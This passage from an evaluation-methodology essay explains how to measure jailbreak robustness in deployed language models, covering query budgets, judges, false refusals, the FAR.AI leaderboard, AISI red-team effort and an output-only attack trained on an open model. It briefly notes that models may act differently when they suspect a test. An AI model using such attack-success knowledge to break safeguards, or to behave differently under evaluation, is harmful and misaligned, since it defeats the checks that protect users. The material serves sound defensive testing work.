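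This check can reveal that a set of attacks is weak, but passing it doesn't mean the set is strong enough for Model T, which has different training and a different classifier. Dividing Model T's success rate by 0.85 would not give its true vulnerability. The gradient-based attacks don't set an upper limit either, since IHO did far better than GCG on the defended models. Comparing the check's results with published ones can also catch technical mistakes, such as the missing space in GCG's target opening, that would be much harder to notice on a closed model.

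### Budget, judge and stopping rule

The automated test makes 40,000 calls, 400 for each of 100 harmful requests. If each call uses 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, the test costs about $440 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the automated judge flags 2% of the replies, people must read 800 of them, which takes 40 hours at three minutes each. Evaluators are most tempted to skip this reading because it is the most expensive part. Those who read only a sample should correct the success rate for the judge's precision.

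A false alarm from the judge can end an attack too early, as happened with Best-of-N, so how much harm it does depends on the stopping rule. Best-of-N and the trained attacker use all their calls on Model T whatever the judge decides, and the rewriting attack stops only when a second judge agrees with the first. Blocked requests count as failed attempts and use up a call, since an attacker would have to pay for them or at least risk being noticed.

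### Reporting success and false refusals

These are invented results for Model T, assuming that the provider agreed to a second run with the classifier off:

| Calls per request | Broken, whole system | Broken, classifier off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 10 | 3% | 14% |
| 100 | 8% | 35% |
| 400 | 12% | 47% |

With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval around 12% runs from about 7% to 20%. The rate was still rising when the budget ran out, so an attacker with more calls would probably do better. The first rows depend on which attack runs first, so the evaluator should also publish a separate curve for each attack family.

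A single success rate can't replace the curve. In results from Anthropic that CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* reproduces, prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% within 200. If every test case had been equally easy, a rate of 0.7% would have grown to about 75% within 200 attempts, so some cases must have been much easier than others. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy summarizing Anthropic's results for Fable 5, gives a prompt-injection success rate of 0.41% and a budget of 200 attempts per scenario, but doesn't make clear whether 0.41% is the rate for each attempt or within all 200, which would imply very different levels of robustness.

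A service that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so the evaluator also sends Model T 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a student's questions about how toxins work. The model declines 12 and the classifier blocks 48, a false-refusal rate of 6%, with an interval of about 5% to 8%. If the provider later adjusts the classifier and reports a lower ASR, the evaluator can repeat this test to see whether the false-refusal rate has risen.

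Anthropic reports how often its safeguards trigger, which is related to false refusals but harder to interpret. It said in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The September card for Fable 5.1 describes a deliberately wide safety margin that blocks some harmless uses, but with fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust.

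Fewer blocks could mean fewer mistakes or more missed attacks. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them rightly, and 5.2 blocked 450 of the same requests. If those 450 include all 100 harmful requests, wrongful blocks fell from 900 to 350. If they include only 50, wrongful blocks fell to 400, but the other 50 harmful requests now get through. Separate tests on harmful and harmless requests would distinguish these cases.

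### An outside test of four deployed models

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organization, came close to part of this design in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, sent the same attacks to four deployed models, using requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and another 500 with guidance from experts:

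| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 guided by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the last two costs in round figures. They are lower bounds, calculated from searches that found nothing. All the costs are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools, and FAR.AI doesn't present them as market prices.

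The contrast between the first two models and the last two is far too large to be chance. Expert guidance also raised the share of jailbreaks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini, even though the experts hadn't tailored the attacks to either model. The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found. Across the ten pairings of these two models with a domain, the success rates of the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93. A cheap random search may therefore be a good way to decide where experts should focus, at least on models that it can break.

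Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts does not rule them out, because their true share could still be as high as 0.38% at 95% confidence. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, about 380,000 untested combinations could work. The 75% threshold also excludes partial failures. A model that gave harmful answers to 70% of the requests under every jailbreak would be counted as having no universal jailbreaks.

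Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as PAIR-style rewriting, but plan to add them later. Their test sets a minimum standard, and they make clear that passing it doesn't show that a model is secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a zero, to help with cyberattacks.

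### What the developers report

Anthropic's documents cover several of the tests in the design for Model T. One of its system cards (safety reports that accompany new models) has sections on single harmful requests, single harmless requests and multi-turn conversations. The card also describes prompt injection testing with outside testers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty.

The conclusions about jailbreaks are mostly qualitative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as Fable 5.1's, and its summary reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The summary doesn't give the number of attempts or hours of work behind this finding, or the number of less severe jailbreaks found. The card for Fable 5.1 states the same conclusion in nearly the same words.

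FAR.AI objects that developers usually compare a model with its predecessor, which shows whether safeguards have improved but not whether they are good enough. For example, according to the statements about Claude, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are each about as robust as Fable 5.1, but readers can't tell from this what it would take to break any of the three.

Some parts of a card describe the model alone, and others describe the system, including its safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer) without the additional safeguards used in production, and the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. This result describes the model's own refusals, whereas the claim about cyber robustness describes the classifiers around it. The two are compatible, but quoting only one would mislead readers about the product.

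OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for the October update of those models, also treats jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection as separate evaluations. Multi-turn tests are useful because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. *Path to Astra* discusses robustness against cyber abuse separately from the model's cyber capability, which OpenAI rates as critical. Robustness matters more for a model this capable because each successful jailbreak gives the attacker more help.

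The figures for Google come from an outside group, FAR.AI. Its 18 random and 231 expert-guided jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro measure the deployed system. Without a run on the model alone, they don't show whether Google's refusal training or its filtering is weaker.

### Measuring effort in hours

The UK AI Security Institute often measures how long its experts need to break a system, rather than counting successes within a fixed budget. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

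In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (testers who act as attackers), reports that the time needed to break some models' safeguards rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A benchmark that averages over all kinds of harm could hide this 30-fold difference. If five of its 100 requests concerned biology, a perfect defence against those five would lower the ASR by at most five percentage points.

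In the institute's data, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvements to investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers and additional training. He reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The difference could come from attackers' greater access, weaker safety training, the lack of classifiers, or all of these.

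More recently, a news report in The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026), said the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. With another system, which the article doesn't name, the team used an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the model gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

Hours are easy to understand and can include the human ingenuity that query budgets leave out, but they depend on who is attacking. A jailbreak that takes a professional team six hours might take a beginner six weeks, or take six minutes for someone who has read about the team's method. Timing also ends when the team succeeds, so it doesn't show whether the jailbreak works on one request or hundreds. To make hours comparable, a report would need to describe the testers' experience, the access they had, what counted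 as a break, and how much computing time ran alongside the human work.

### The GLM-5.3-Flash test and a suspended account

Limbach and colleagues wanted to test their output-only attack, IHO, on a commercial service with undisclosed defences. They chose GLM-5.3-Flash, a low-cost reasoning model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They knew a content classifier was in use because the service refused some of their requests, but they didn't know how it worked and didn't try to adapt the attack to it.

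Each attack had 128 attempts per request, and a request counted as broken if StrongREJECT scored any reply above 0.8:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 22.5% |
| Untrained attacker | 27.5% |
| IHO, trained on GLM-5.3-Flash | 85.0% |
| IHO, trained on Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5% |

Limbach and colleagues had picked Jailbreak-R1 because it was the strongest earlier attack in their other experiments, but here the untrained attacker did slightly better. The percentages fit a set of 40 requests, which would put the two versions of IHO only three requests apart, too close to say which is stronger. The gap between either version and the earlier attacks is much too large to be chance.

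These figures aren't corrected for the judge's mistakes. After people read a sample of the replies, the estimate for IHO fell but stayed high. The test also didn't include GLM without its classifier, so it can't show whether the model or the classifier let the attacks through. It covers only two attacks besides IHO, and GLM-5.3-Flash would have looked moderately robust if the team had tried only those two.

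The 92.5% result is more worrying for a provider because the attacker trained entirely on an open model. GLM's provider would have seen none of that training, only a limited number of attempts per request. Limbach and colleagues suggest that Qwen was a better training target because it is easier to break, which gives the attacker more successes to learn from. This supports testing attacks on an open model before a closed one, since testers can use the open model to improve the attack set as well as check it.

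The team chose GLM after first considering models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they held a research access grant for red teaming. They then decided not to attack Anthropic's models for similar reasons.

Suspension is also a safeguard, and a malicious user sending the same prompts might well have lost their account. In that sense OpenAI's defences worked, but suspending testers prevents outsiders from checking the rest of those defences and skews published results towards models whose providers tolerate attacks. A provider could solve part of this by exempting approved testers from suspension and logging when it would have suspended them. The evaluator could then report two results for the same attack, one with no suspension and one where the attacker loses their account after, say, the fiftieth flagged request. The second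 would still overstate the protection, because attackers can open new accounts.

### Testing more than one system prompt

Model T's customers will write their own system prompts, and a test that uses only the default prompt could miss their effects. Besides the personality prompts, Park and colleagues tried 15 ordinary role prompts that users had shared online. For one model and attack, the ASR was 14% with the default prompt. A prompt to act as a philosophy tutor raised it by 50 percentage points, and one to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

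When the researchers rewrote each personality prompt ten times for one model and attack, the average ASR put the five personalities in the same order as the original prompts had, so the effect isn't just an accident of wording. But the order doesn't carry over to other models and attacks, so an evaluator can't look up the riskiest prompt and test only that one. For instance, the conscientious personality added 56 points to the score-based attack on Llama-2-7B, 4 points to PAIR and nothing to a third attack.

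Models with the same default result can also vary by different amounts. The score-based attack succeeded 88% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 90% on Llama-3.1-8B under default conditions. Across the five personalities, its success rate ranged from 72% to 84% on the first and from 38% to 86% on the second. Park and colleagues propose summarizing this with an indicator:

stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the ASR across states)

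where the ASR is a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0.88 for Llama-3-8B and 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, a model that fails all the time is perfectly stable by this measure. Vicuna-7B has the highest value in the comparison, 0.98, because the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time in every state. The highest ASR across the states tested would be more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a model.

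For Model T, the evaluator could repeat the whole test under the default and five system prompts typical of its customers. This would raise the cost of the calls from $440 to $2,640 and add reading time. A cheaper version would replay only the successful and nearly successful attacks under the extra prompts. It would give a lower bound, as Park's figures do, because the attacks were prepared for the default state, and attacks prepared for another state might do better. All seven of Park's models are small and open, so the amount of variation in larger commercial models is unclear.

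A model's tendency to treat requests as possible tests could matter in a similar way, and an evaluator can't switch it off. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 flagged possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model refuses more often when it detects signs of a test, a standard collection of harmful requests will overstate its robustness. Requests written to look like real traffic would reduce the problem, but the evaluator couldn't be sure it was gone.

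### Should evaluators see what users can't?

A provider could give evaluators the scores or weights that it hides from customers. The best argument for doing so is that a text-only test can run out of budget before it finds existing weaknesses. An evaluator with scores doesn't need repeated sampling to detect small improvements in an attack, so it can search much further for the same money. Attackers may also have more time than evaluators, and the provider may later expose scores or lose control of the weights.

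With access to the weights, an evaluator could also examine the model's internal activations. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-2-13B, recorded just before the model began to reply. It distinguished successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUROC of about 0.97, meaning that it ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one about 97% of the time. Its average output for each of six operational states also correlated closely with the state's ASR (0.94). On the 15 role prompts, which were not in its training data, the AUROC was still 0.89, but the correlation with the ASR was considerably weaker (0.61). An evaluator could use such a classifier to screen thousands of system prompts without generating or judging any replies, then attack the model under the riskiest ones. However, the experiment covers only one small model and one attack.

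The benefit of more access to a model depends on whether someone has the skill and time to adapt the attacks. An evaluator who received the weights but ran only GCG could end up more reassured, with less justification, than one who had access only to the model's text output.

A successful attack that requires full access also provides little evidence about what customers can do, and providers have reasons to refuse such access. Weights can leak, and scores reveal more about a model than its text does, which could help competitors copy it. Anthropic already treats training other models on Claude's replies as a threat.

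Providers can offer useful access without handing over weights. They could run the evaluator's attacks on their own machines and return scores for the whole system, including the classifier's. They could also switch the classifier off for part of the test. Anthropic has much of what this requires. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one model with two levels of safeguards, so an approved tester could send the same attacks to both to measure what Fable's stricter safeguards add. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release, but testing that model doesn't by itself test Fable's classifiers.

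A version of the model with reduced safety training, like the one Anthropic used to measure Opus 5.5's ability to run influence campaigns, would help evaluators judge vague answers. If this version answers the same request in detail, the safeguards are probably why the ordinary model's answer is vague. If both answers are vague, the model may simply be unable to answer, and it would be a mistake to count the request as a success for the safeguards.

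The provider of a service like Model T seems to have good reason to share scores and offer a run without the classifier, because both make the test more thorough at little risk to the provider. It has less reason to share weights unless it plans to publish them or considers theft likely. In either case, the evaluator should report the results for each level of access separately. If an attack with scores breaks 40 requests and the output-only attacks break 12, customers can already break those 12. A more patient attacker might break the other 28, and the provider can use them to improve its safeguards before that happens.
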